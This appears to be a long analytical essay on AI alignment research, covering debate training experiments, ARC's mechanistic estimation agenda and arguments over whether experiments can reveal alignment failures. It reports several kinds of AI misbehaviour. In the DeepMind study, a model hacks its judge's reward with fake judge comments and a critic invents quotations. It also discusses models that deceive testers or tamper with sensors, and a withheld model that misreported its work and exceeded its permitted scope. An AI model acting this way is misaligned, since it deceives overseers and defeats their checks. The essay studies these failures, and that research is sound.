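Debate is a training method, so the most relevant experiments train debaters to win. In an early example, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debaters argued about stories the judge could not see. The training improved the judge's accuracy by about 4%, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

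Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train prover-estimator debate. Their prover and estimator both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with one billion parameters. The debates concerned reading-comprehension questions about passages of up to several thousand words:

1. The prover broke the claim that a given answer was correct into subclaims.
2. The estimator gave each subclaim a probability, and the prover chose one to pursue.
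3. Larger commercial models decided by majority vote whether the last subclaim was true.
4. Training adjusted the estimator after every round of debates to make its probabilities more accurate. It adjusted the prover after every fifth round, using reinforcement learning to increase its reward.

Training lasted up to 100 rounds, which allowed only about 20 updates to the prover. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear trend, and the prover's reward was mostly negative. Runs with models of three and eight billion parameters did no better.

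Guan and Hou conclude that the failure reflects a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theorem and what reinforcement learning can achieve, and is not merely a matter of scale. They are right that the theorem leaves open whether training will reach the equilibrium, but their experiment is weak evidence that the mismatch is structural. They describe agents that converge to degenerate strategies, yet their own measurements show that the prover hardly changed from its starting model. Because the prover learned so little, the experiment cannot show where the incentives lead.

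The transcripts suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the models were too small to play the game at all. In the sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50% even though it had access to the passage. Guan and Hou list small models and shallow debates among their limitations, and acknowledge that they never measured obfuscation. To blame the incentives, they would need to show that the same models could learn the task under a different reward, or that models able to break down an argument properly still failed to improve.

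Guan and Hou's version also differs from the current protocol because its estimator gave a separate probability for each subclaim, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues require probabilities for combinations of subclaims. Guan and Hou's result is a good reason to test whether a model can produce sensible subclaims and probabilities before starting a training run, as they recommend, but it doesn't justify abandoning the protocol.

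### Training a larger model against a weaker judge

The closest published experiment to debate training on a frontier model comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite acted as judge and was not trained. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in training.

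In each debate, "Alice" solved a problem, "Bob" criticised the solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the fraction of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining fraction. A single model played both parts. The researchers compared this with training Alice on the judge's votes without a critic.

Without Bob, the critic, Alice learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held up. Her best accuracy with Bob was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when the researchers used the correct answers as the reward, so debate recovered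 about 45% of the gap between the latter two.

The lasting accuracy is more important than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop training. However, the debate runs used a learning rate a quarter as large, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Slower learning may explain part of the delay before Alice began to exploit the judge.

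Bob did not learn to be honest. In early runs with no length limit, he won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so the researchers limited him to 150 words. Even then, he learned to quibble over the wording of problems. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded for winning and disputed them anyway. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotations. Alice still became more accurate, presumably because correct solutions survived his attacks more often than incorrect ones.

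That may be good enough for a developer who wants better solutions and will never deploy the critic. It is further from meeting the safety case's requirement that both debaters be honest at equilibrium. Because one model played both roles, the training that improved its mathematics also taught it to bluff.

Other groups disagree about how much the contest itself contributes. Kenton and colleagues describe an experiment by Wells and others (2026) in which solutions also became more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton's group suspects the results differed because that experiment used easier problems. Gould and others (2026) imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and keeping those that did best with the judge. They found that adding a critic helped, but selecting for stronger critiques added little. In preliminary runs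 of the DeepMind experiments, however, using a fixed critic worked no better than using none. If Gould's group is right, developers could get most of the benefit from an ordinary critic without training it to win.

Kenton and colleagues also looked for signs that training had stabilised. They matched each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa, and found little consistent improvement after about 40% of training. This is a step towards the evidence that the safety case needs, but it would not detect a model that was holding back in both roles. Buhl and colleagues suggest the stricter check of freezing Alice, continuing to train Bob against her, and seeing whether her reward falls.

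### Testing for obfuscated arguments

None of these training experiments measured how often a debater won with an argument whose flaw neither side could find. One DeepMind experiment comes close. Bob, trained with the correct verdicts, learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument is in much the same position. But the researchers point out that a stubborn or erratic judge would produce the same result, and they did not test whether Bob could locate the errors.

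Irving's complaint that later experiments were too weak to detect obfuscation therefore still seems fair. If a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for one question in fifty, a 100-question test like the benchmark trial would contain about two such questions, with a 13% chance of containing none. If the tactic lowered the judge's accuracy from 75% to 73%, researchers would need about 7,500 questions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold.

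Choosing questions on which obfuscation is likely would take much less effort. Researchers could build a test from the 2020 example of a large number that is not prime. If they multiply two large primes themselves, they will know which range contains a factor, but the debaters will not. They could then record who wins and check whether an honest debater ever identifies the false subclaim. They could also add questions whose arguments are equally long but stable, such as those whose conclusions rest on many independent pieces of evidence. Equal results on both kinds of question would count against the theory.

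The debates would also need several levels of subclaims, since a debater cannot hide a flaw when there is only a single critique. The debaters would have to be capable enough to break down an argument sensibly, and they would have to train long enough to discover obfuscation if it is rewarded. A fixed critic and open consultancy would be suitable comparisons.

Finding suitable questions outside mathematics is harder. *When does debate help a weak judge* dropped several well-known collections because the recorded answers were often wrong, and others because its models already solved nearly all the questions. Wrong answer keys are especially harmful in debate experiments. If the key marks a false claim as true, an honest debater who refutes it appears to have misled the judge, and the error is easy to mistake for a failure of debate.

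Researchers could start without training any models. They could show physics arguments like those from 2020, and sound arguments of the same length, to a few dozen physicists. This would show how often the flaws are too hard to find and how often the original debaters just missed them.

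## Replacing a worst-case goal with a weaker one

When a worst-case goal turns out to be too hard, a theorist can look for a weaker goal that would still be useful. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has done this twice since its work on ELK. It first replaced proofs about networks with estimates that new evidence can overturn. In 2025 it adopted the more specific aim of predicting a network's average output at least as well as random sampling does.

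### From proofs to revisable estimates

People who understood a network well enough might hope to prove that it never behaves dangerously. ARC argues in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that this is unrealistic for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways that are irrelevant to the behaviour in question, and these worst-case allowances add up. Jason Gross and others proved several lower bounds on the accuracy of one small network. Checking every input gave the tightest bound and the longest proof, and shorter proofs gave looser bounds.

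It is also hard to prove that something has no structure. People expect a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be zeros because they know of nothing that favours one digit over another, but in 2024 ARC described a proof of this as out of reach.

ARC therefore turned to heuristic explanations, which are best guesses that assume no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and which change when someone points out more. In 2022 Christiano and two colleagues had proposed formalising their main assumption, the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise.

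For example, we can estimate how many pairs of primes below a million differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. A number near *n* is prime with a probability of about 1/ln *n*. If *n* and *n* + 2 were independent, both would be prime with a probability of about 1/(ln *n*)², which gives about 6,200 pairs. But if *n* is odd, *n* + 2 is also odd, which makes pairs more common. Divisibility by 3 and by larger primes makes them somewhat less common. Correcting for these effects raises the estimate to about 8,250, compared with the true number of 8,169.

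The first estimate was about a quarter too low, and the error was not visible in the calculation. Unlike a proven bound, which later discoveries cannot overturn, a heuristic estimate is only as reliable as the search for structure that preceded it.

ARC needed a way to tell when that search is complete, and proposed counting the surprise that remains, in bits. An event with a probability of 1 in 2*ᵏ* costs *k* bits. In ARC's example, a circuit of logic gates has eight on/off inputs and always outputs "true":

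- With no explanation, each of the 256 input patterns could have given either output, so the total surprise is 256 bits.
- The last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" for three of its four possible inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit and reduces the total to about 107.
- The lower half of the circuit turns out to be the exact negation of the upper half. Checking this gate by gate brings the cost of the explanation to 23 bits, but leaves nothing unexplained, because a statement or its negation is always true.

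If the total is no larger than the amount of selection that produced the behaviour, we have no reason to expect a better explanation. For a trained network, that selection is what training did to the weights.

### Matching random sampling

Surprise is an awkward measure of progress, and ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses a simpler one. Suppose developers have a detector that flags a model's catastrophic outputs, and they want to know how often the model will produce one. The usual method is to run the model on random inputs and count the flagged outputs. If catastrophes happen once in a billion inputs, a million runs will probably contain none.

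Knowledge of the model's structure could help. In ARC's example, the detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, and analysis of the model shows that they are independent. If each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million samples, whereas observing a catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

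ARC's conjecture is called the matching sampling principle. In its average-case form, it concerns networks of a given design with random weights θ. Let μ(θ) be a network's true average output and σ²(θ) the variance of its output across inputs. Running the network on *N* random inputs and averaging gives an expected squared error of σ²(θ)/*N*. The principle is that for every design and every *N* there is a "mechanistic" estimator *G* that takes no longer than roughly *N* runs and satisfies

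average over θ of (*G*(θ) − μ(θ))² ≤ average over θ of σ²(θ)/*N*.

An estimator is mechanistic if it works from the network's structure and never assumes that unobserved outputs resemble observed ones. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a precise mathematical statement.

A more ambitious form covers every possible choice of weights, but the estimator gets an explanation of the network that is about as long as the list of weights. To prevent the explanation from just containing the answer, ARC requires the estimator to do well on randomly chosen questions about the network.

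An estimator that only matched sampling would not be accurate enough for safety. If a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion, the typical error from a million samples is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, or thirty times the probability itself. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling in every case to do far better on trained networks, because those networks have more structure to exploit. The safety application depends on this improvement, which the principle does not guarantee.

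The principle also covers only average accuracy, whereas in ARC's plan developers would search for the inputs most likely to cause a catastrophe and train the model to lower the estimate. Both steps could favour cases in which the estimate is too low. In his account of the research agenda, Mike Winer of ARC therefore calls for an estimator that is robust to adversaries, a more demanding goal than the average-case principle.

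Any mistakes in the detector also affect the estimate, and a model more capable than the detector might learn to fool it. ARC's intended remedy is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looks good but came from an unusual internal process. Detecting such outputs is close to the original problem of the diamond in the vault. Winer writes that he cannot begin to articulate how the method would work, and ARC has mostly set it aside.

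### An example from number theory

Winer illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation by asking what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count, so 10 = 2 × 5 has two and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Suppose a computer factors 1,000 of these numbers, chosen at random, and finds that 520 have an even number of prime factors.

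A sampler estimates 52%, assuming the other billion numbers divide in the same way. A mechanistic estimator starts at 50%, because there is no known reason for either kind to be more common. It treats the result for one number as uninformative about the others, so the 1,000 results count only for the numbers checked and move the estimate to about 50.000002%.

The sampler's typical error is about 1.6 percentage points. If the numbers behave like independent coin tosses, the mechanistic estimator's error is about 0.0015 points, and a sampler would need about a billion numbers to match it. But if nearly all numbers were of the even kind, sampling would reveal this at once, while the mechanistic estimate would stay near 50% even after a thousand even results in a row. ARC accepts that such an estimator can perform terribly, but argues that so strong a pattern must have a reason, which someone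 could supply to the estimator as advice.

Winer notes that mathematicians can prove the 50% assumption, at least in the long run, but had not proved the independence assumption, which would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) credits the computer-checked proof of that hypothesis in November 2026 to Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude.

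The proof establishes how large the imbalance between the two kinds of number can become. After *N* tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by around √*N*. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the imbalance between even and odd kinds grows no faster than *N* raised to any power above ½. So in the long run, the total that Winer's estimate depends on is about as well balanced as coin tosses would make it. The hypothesis alone gives no explicit margin of error for 2³⁰, but a computer could factor every number up to that point and count how many are of each kind.

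Independence is false if taken literally, and the proof does not establish it. Doubling a number adds one prime factor, so the result for a number is always the opposite of the result for its double. A better mechanistic estimator would use this fact. Other patterns could exist among particular numbers and cancel out in the total. Sarvadaman Chowla's conjecture about patterns among neighbouring numbers is a separate question.

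The proof is also weak evidence about neural networks. Mathematicians had widely assumed the hypothesis for decades (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026) and had built many other results on it (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, 2026). The proof therefore confirms one well-supported expectation, but experts had also trusted the 3SUM hypothesis, which turned out to be false. Training also selects a network's weights, and may create exactly the relationships that a presumption of independence leaves out, whereas nobody selected the prime numbers for their behaviour.

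### Networks with random weights

The clearest success for the new goal is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They aimed to estimate each output's average over normally distributed inputs.

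A network's average output can be estimated without running it, starting with a single unit. If the unit's input follows a standard normal distribution and the unit replaces negative values with zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. A unit in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its input is also roughly normal, and the calculation can continue from layer to layer.

The approximation is imperfect because the outputs are correlated and their sum is not exactly normal. The method therefore tracks cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with averages and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the true distribution departs from one. Tracking cumulants up to order *K* gives an average squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/*nᴷ*, where the width *n* is the number of units in a layer.

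For a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm reaches a given accuracy about *n* times faster than sampling, apart from constant factors. The proof requires polynomial activation functions (the rule each unit applies to its input) and an accuracy high enough that sampling would need at least on the order of *n*² inputs. The experiments used the more common units that replace negative values with zero. They measured the gain in arithmetic operations at a width of 256:

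| Hidden layers | Result compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times fewer operations |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times fewer |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once the method tracked fourth-order cumulants |

According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised the code for the hardware.

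The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. The researchers replaced the last layer of units with ones that output 1 if their input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of an unusual event. Using about as much computation as taking 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. With the same amount of computation, sampling would usually produce no such event and give an estimate of zero.

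Theory was necessary to make the method work. The correlation between two different units shrinks as the network gets wider, but a unit's correlation with itself does not, so a simple approximation leaves an error that remains however wide the network is. The analysis led Wu and colleagues to two corrections. When they removed both, the error stopped falling with width, as they had predicted.

They also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, without running either network on sample inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

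These results show that it is possible to do better than running the network and observing its outputs. But random weights are a favourable case because the many small contributions to each unit are nearly independent. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the method would drop them. ARC compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimator after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder.

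### Very small trained networks

ARC's *AlgZoo* shows how much harder this is. It is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, released in January 2026 as test cases. The networks ARC has studied most are trained to read a list of numbers one at a time and then give the position of the second-largest.

The network for lists of two numbers has 10 weights and makes about one mistake in 13,000. Researchers derived that rate from the weights with a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs. The network for lists of three has 32 weights and is 98.5% accurate. The researchers think they more or less understand it, and their method of estimating its accuracy is about as efficient as sampling.

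The researchers have not managed this for a network with 432 weights, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out what five of its 16 internal units do. These units track the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out one earlier number. This makes sense because the second-largest number in a list becomes the largest once the maximum is left out. The researchers used the same idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that is 99% accurate.

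The other eleven units are mostly too densely interconnected for this kind of analysis. The researchers could not match most of the trained units to those in their hand-built network, and they did not account for the errors in their approximations, so they can describe part of the network's strategy but cannot derive its 95.3% accuracy from it. Running the network on 10,000 random lists would estimate that accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would regard a mechanistic estimate that matched sampling on this network as a major breakthrough, and has posed finding one as an open challenge.

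Current methods cannot handle the structure that training creates, which is also where any deception would be. Size is not the main obstacle, since the random networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256 had about 330,000 weights.

### Watching the network form

If programs can be obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that their text is hard to understand, no efficient method can interpret the weights of every trained network. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by watching training and recording each piece of structure as it appears in the weights.

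The obfuscation theorems concern an observer who sees only the finished model. Someone who watched the model being made may know what it hides, just as someone who watched a magician stack a deck knows the order of the cards, even if the deck looks shuffled.

In ARC's formal version, a training algorithm turns a random seed into weights, and an explaining algorithm receives the same seed and produces an explanation. The explaining algorithm may take about as long as training, which would double the total running time. ARC considers this a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. The estimates have to match sampling on average over seeds.

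An estimator that has a record of training can treat the weights as a typical product of a known process, instead of having to handle any weights an adversary might have chosen. Suppose a training algorithm generates many random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. Someone who watched the search would expect that network to have a high average, even without being able to prove it from the weights alone, while someone who saw only the network would have no way to explain its high average.

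Replacing a worst-case goal with an average over seeds can hide rare failures. An estimator could be accurate for 999 training runs and badly wrong about the one that produced a deceptive model.

ARC's approach is also still mostly a plan. One idea is to give the estimator a compressed description of the weights, but ARC doubts that this works as stated. It might fail, for instance, if a network begins by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse. By late 2025 researchers had made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights in which only the second is trained. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be a huge red flag. The obfuscation theorems do not rule out ARC's plan, but there is very little evidence that it can work on trained networks.

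### Objections from a former ARC researcher

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of the plan. In 2025 he published a detailed account of the obstacles and put the full plan's chance of success at about zero.

Matolcsi's greatest worry was about facts that a network learns from data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing inside the network explains those events. An explanation of the network therefore has to take some facts of this kind as given. But if it also takes as given that "the model behaves well whenever the prompt asks it to", it will miss a model that is only pretending to behave well. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts to take as given.

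A related problem was how to divide the effort of explaining. For example, a model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A search for better explanations might use up its computation rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity before it reached anything relevant to deception.

An ARC researcher who had returned to the organisation answered in 2026 that the plan had changed on both points. ARC had once been prepared to accept some facts about pure computation without explanation, such as the value of a queen in chess. It now aims to explain all of them and to take only facts about the outside data as given, preferably the simplest ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so an explanation should not need to assume it.

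The researcher also thought effort no longer needed to be rationed among questions. Training would build up a single explanation about as large as the network, and the estimator would handle unstructured details by spending more time on them. Matolcsi said he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond.

The reply answers the objection as he stated it, but requires the agenda to achieve more. The researcher acknowledged that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps, which include explaining trained networks that perform purely computational tasks. One of these is the 432-weight network, which finds the second-largest number in a list. That task involves no facts about the outside world, which at least makes the plan easier to test.

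Matolcsi also asked what would happen if the AI system guarding the vault built another AI system or hired people to do the job. An explanation based only on the helpers' competence and goals could not distinguish protecting the diamond from faking the picture. The researcher agreed, and said that ARC's methods could not guarantee the alignment of systems that an aligned AI builds. A more practical problem is that companies often continue training an existing model, and ARC would then have no explanation of the earlier training. Matolcsi thought they might have to start from scratch.

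In 2025, another ARC researcher defended the work on different grounds, arguing that the best reason for it was to reach an intermediate goal, a theory of heuristic explanations developed enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. The researcher thought such a theory would probably be useful for something even if the full plan failed, as a complete understanding of a network's mechanisms would be. Matolcsi agreed that the theory would be exciting but doubted that it could avoid the problem of facts learned from data.

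After discussing this with others, the researcher largely conceded the point, because any model realistic enough to raise alignment problems will have learned from real data. The researcher had found one exception, estimating rare events when the inputs and the catastrophe are both exactly defined, but did not find it especially compelling. It might still be useful for systems that work in board games, formal mathematics or simulated environments, where Wu and colleagues note that people can specify the inputs exactly. Even this modest application requires estimates that work on trained networks, so the 432-weight network is also a fair test of the intermediate goal.

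## Whether experiments would reveal the failure

We can check an estimate for the 432-weight network by running the network and counting its mistakes. Few alignment methods allow such a simple check. Some objectors predict a failure that the measurements used in development would miss. They and the experimenters then both expect good results, so good results can't settle their disagreement. Trial and error also requires people to survive the failures they learn from. Together, these worries are the strongest argument for the theory-first approach.

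### When nobody sees what went wrong

Wentworth set out much of this argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth thinks humanity probably survives if this works for AI, so anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe should mostly study the ways it can fail. He gives examples that don't require either of the two failures that were already well known, in which AI abilities jump so suddenly that the first design has to be right, or a system behaves well to deceive the people testing it.

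In one of them, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers respond by making the program fail silently. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers have the same problems as before, and over time probably more. Wentworth thinks training on human feedback similarly removes the faults that people notice and favours behaviour whose faults they overlook, even if the model is not capable enough to plan a deception.

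In a small example of this from Google DeepMind's debate experiments, a model learned to insert comments posing as the judge's. The researchers could see the model's accuracy fall only because they had the correct answers. This supports Wentworth's account of the mechanism, but also shows that experimenters can study the mechanism wherever they have the correct answers.

Another example is a design for a cheap fusion generator that works as promised. Its owner shares the plans without asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. No test of the generator's output would prompt the owner to ask.

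Wentworth also imagines a medieval lord whose enemy is making a strange powder. One AI adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says that making it is a ritual that lets the enemy see from afar. Wentworth's objection to debate is that the lord knows too little to judge between them, even after hearing them argue. But the lord could test the powder by setting fire to a pinch of it from a safe distance. Wentworth thinks it would be unwise to follow an untrusted adviser's recipe for explosives, but testing a pinch is much less dangerous than testing a barrel and would settle the question.

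Leaded petrol is a better example because no small, quick experiment could reproduce its main harm. Laboratory tests could show that engines ran more smoothly on it, but not what decades of exhaust would do to people. Yet doctors had long known that lead is poisonous, and some objected in the 1920s. Because they understood the mechanism, they had better grounds for worry than people who had only tested the product. An objection to an alignment method deserves similar weight if it identifies a mechanism that people already understand.

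In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth applies the argument to ELK through Carol, the newcomer who notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people rely on. In extreme cases, the developers could not see what needed repair or check whether a repair had worked, and would have no accurate signal to train on. Carol briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors, a question Wentworth considers the real core of ELK.

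Experimenters can partly avoid Carol's difficulty by staging the tampering themselves and keeping a separate record of what really happened. Researchers have tested reporters on measurement tampering this way. Such tests show whether a reporter detects the kinds of tampering that people know how to stage, but not whether it would detect tampering that depends on physics nobody knows.

### One attempt at the dangerous level

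Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that people have to align AI correctly on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but if the critical try failed, nobody would be left to learn from it.

Yudkowsky thinks people would work out which alignment ideas succeed if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, so he is not claiming that alignment is impossible. He does not ask for a guarantee either, and would accept a powerful system that had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Pointing out that developers can do without certainty therefore does not answer his argument, although it is a good answer to many of the impossibility theorems.

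His argument depends on a difference between the systems people can safely study and the first dangerous one. Developers cannot train a system by letting it kill people and then penalising it, so good behaviour learned in safe conditions has to carry over to dangerous ones. A more intelligent system also has more options, so new problems may appear and old ones may return after developers thought they had fixed them. For example, a system might show no sign of wanting to replace its programmers until it sees a way to succeed.

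Yudkowsky expects AI systems to deceive their testers, among other problems. If deception is typical in how early it appears, about half of the other problems would appear only in systems that were already deceiving their testers. He offers this as a guess from ignorance, and the fraction could be much smaller or larger.

The argument's strength depends on the size of the gap. If abilities grow gradually and a partly misaligned system does limited damage, the last safe system may be a good guide to the first dangerous one. A commenter on Wentworth's 2022 post objected to treating trial and error as either working or failing. Fields differ in how many attempts they allow and how quickly they get reliable feedback. People can also restate a problem to make trial and error easier, as ARC did when it turned ELK into a game of proposals and counterexamples.

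### The case for learning by doing

The most developed defence of experiments came in a comment on Wentworth's 2024 post. The commenter agreed that most alignment work on current AI systems targets problems that are easy to study rather than those that matter most. But the commenter thought Wentworth committed a "nirvana fallacy" when he concluded that the whole field had gone astray, because he dismissed real progress for falling short of a complete solution.

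The commenter compared him to older specialists in language and computer vision who said that neural networks only matched patterns. They thought a network that wrote fluent sentences had learned grammar but not meaning, so making it larger brought nobody closer to real intelligence. They had reasons for this view, since early networks often failed at simple reasoning, but they were wrong to conclude that such networks were no progress at all. The commenter thought that even the sceptics now had to admit, grudgingly, that neural networks were a big step forward.

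The commenter also estimated that at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, are useless for building general AI. The field has advanced very quickly anyway, so a large amount of poor alignment research doesn't show that there is no good alignment research.

Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but complained that in alignment the most popular work is poor too. He proposed judging a result by whether it will generalise, that is, whether it will still matter once people have solved the rest of the problem and several other things have changed in unpredictable ways. The commenter replied that this would have been hard to judge for neural networks too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and nobody knew whether its stories about unicorns were a first step towards general AI or just an amusement.

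They agreed about interpretability, which Wentworth thought might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. The commenter then listed other promising work:

- building models that show a predicted failure
- studying why networks generalise
- making reward models that stay accurate when training exploits them heavily
- scalable oversight, including repairs to debate

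Wentworth called all of these basically useless for aligning AI significantly smarter than people, except for one theoretical approach to generalisation. He did not argue this for each one. Another commenter complained that critics like Wentworth keep repeating a general worry without connecting it to the details of particular papers, although experimenters are often willing to change direction when someone does.

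Both sides overlooked a weakness in the comparison with neural networks. A language model gets a worse score when it predicts the wrong word, whatever anyone believes about meaning, so the people who enlarged these networks could tell that the networks were improving. Alignment researchers have an equally reliable score only where they can check the answers. The comparison is therefore a good argument for experiments in mathematics or with staged tampering, but it gives little support to experiments in which people judge answers by whether they look right.

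Theorists also have trouble getting feedback. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is sceptical of Christiano's work on heuristic arguments because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition. A researcher whom MIRI once supported credits it with important results but thinks it was also an echo chamber that engaged too little with earlier research.

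Theorists get feedback on whether their conclusions follow from their assumptions. For example, other researchers found the error in the first proof for prover-estimator debate by reading it. But checking a proof cannot show whether its assumptions fit real networks or judges. A theorist who never looks at a trained network could work for years on a difficulty that networks don't have.

One pessimist in the same discussion thought that the field as it stood in 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by working piecemeal on easy ones, but that this would take far too long. On that view, the dispute is about time as well as method. A slow experiment may be worth running if dangerous systems are decades away, but not if they are two years away.

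### What theory can establish in advance

An alignment researcher argued in 2021 that working on alignment is like trying to cure a disease that hasn't appeared yet. Scientists test predictions and engineers repair what breaks, but neither can do so directly with a system that doesn't exist. He recommended borrowing from theoretical computer science, whose researchers are good at learning about problems they cannot solve.

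Smoothed analysis explains why some worst cases do not matter. The simplex method, which finds the best way to divide limited resources, takes exponential time in the worst case but is fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed why by making small random changes to each input before measuring the running time. The slow cases are so isolated that a slight change almost always turns them into fast ones.

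A theorist could also ask how much a counterexample to an alignment method depends on exact details. A small change in training might remove a failure that requires a predictor with several exact and unusual features, but it won't remove one that occurs in almost any large predictor. In 2021, Alex Turner and others gave a pessimistic version of this comparison. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most variants of any goal reward an agent for gaining power, which makes the safe goals the exceptions. However, the theorem counts possible goals and does not establish which ones developers will give to AI systems.

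Another technique is to test a method on an easier version of its task. If the method fails, it will probably fail on the full task too, but success does not show that it can handle the full task.

Experimenters have to make sure their version is easier than the real problem. Guan and Hou's debates used a model with one billion parameters, which was too weak to break a claim into sensible parts. Debate can be harder to get working with a small model than with a large one, so this failure isn't evidence that larger models would fail.

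Computer scientists have also proved that some techniques cannot, on their own, settle whether P equals NP, so they can quickly dismiss any attempted proof that uses only those techniques. ELK researchers can use the human simulator in the same way, to reject any argument for a reporter that rests only on the reporter matching the human labels. The human simulator does not rule out reporters supported by other arguments.

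### What a passed test is worth

People who disagree about whether an objection is right can still agree on how informative a particular test would be. They need to estimate the chance that the method passes if the objection is right and the chance that it passes if the objection is wrong. After a pass, the odds that the objection is right are the prior odds multiplied by the first chance and divided by the second.

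Suppose researchers start with even odds that the objection is right. If the method would pass a test 90% of the time when the objection is right and 95% of the time when it is wrong, a pass multiplies those odds by 0.90/0.95, which lowers the probability that the objection is right from 50% to about 49%. If the 90% were instead 20%, a pass would lower the probability to about 17%.

| Chance of passing if the objection is right | Chance of passing if it is wrong | Probability that it is right after a pass | After a failure |
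|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 49% | 67% |
| 20% | 95% | 17% | 94% |
| 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |

A 100-question test of debate belongs near the top of the table if only a couple of its questions allow an obfuscated argument. A test made up entirely of such questions might belong in the second row.

It would take 29 passes on the test in the first row to move the odds as far as one pass on the test in the second. Even that assumes the passes are independent. If the test misses the flaw for the same reason every time, the later passes add nothing, so a long list of encouraging papers may not change an informed sceptic's mind.

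The conclusion also depends on how confident someone was before the test. Someone who was 90% confident in the objection would still be about 65% confident after a pass on the better test, and would be right to want more experiments. Someone who started at even odds might already be satisfied.

A test also loses value when developers train against it. If they keep adjusting a model until it passes, it will pass whether or not the objection is right, so the result belongs in the last row. The same thing happened to the software executive's dashboard. Developers can avoid this by keeping some tests out of training and using them rarely.

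### What tests caught and missed in 2026

The year's clearest success for testing came in September, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

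Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less "lazy". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and having it persist at difficult tasks. Because OpenAI measured both, it could see that the model had become more persistent but worse at staying within scope.

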